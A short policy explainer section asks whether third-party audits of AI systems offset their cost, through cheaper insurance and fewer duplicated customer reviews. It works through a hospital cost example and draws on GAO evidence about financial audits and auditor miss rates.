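### Do audits save money elsewhere?

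An audit might reduce a company's other costs. Insurers might charge the company less if they can see how it controls its AI, and customers might accept one audit report instead of each doing their own review. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* argues that counting only compliance costs misses wider effects, including higher consumer prices and changes in consumer trust.

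Suppose 200 hospitals each spend 20 hours checking the same diagnostic tool, at $100 an hour, for a total of $400,000. If a $250,000 audit cut each review to five hours, the hospitals would save $300,000, more than the audit cost. But the developer would pay for the audit, and would have to charge more or win extra customers to recover the cost.

The closest evidence, which is suggestive, comes from finance. GAO cites studies in which newly listed companies that could disclose less paid more to raise money because investors demanded better terms. But the 2012 law that exempted these companies from the auditor's check also relaxed other disclosure rules, so the studies can't isolate the value of that check. Two representatives of credit rating agencies told GAO that a voluntary check would increase their confidence in a company's accounts, while another said it might not affect the company's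 rating.

Auditors also miss many problems. A 2023 study cited by GAO looked at companies that had to correct their accounts. Auditors had warned only 34% of them about their controls during the period of the errors or the year before, and had given the other 66% a favourable opinion.

For AI, the savings are still mostly predicted. An insurer or hospital would want to know what the auditor had tested before relying on the report. An Illinois audit could show that a developer followed its own framework, but a hospital would still need to check whether the tool worked on its patients.
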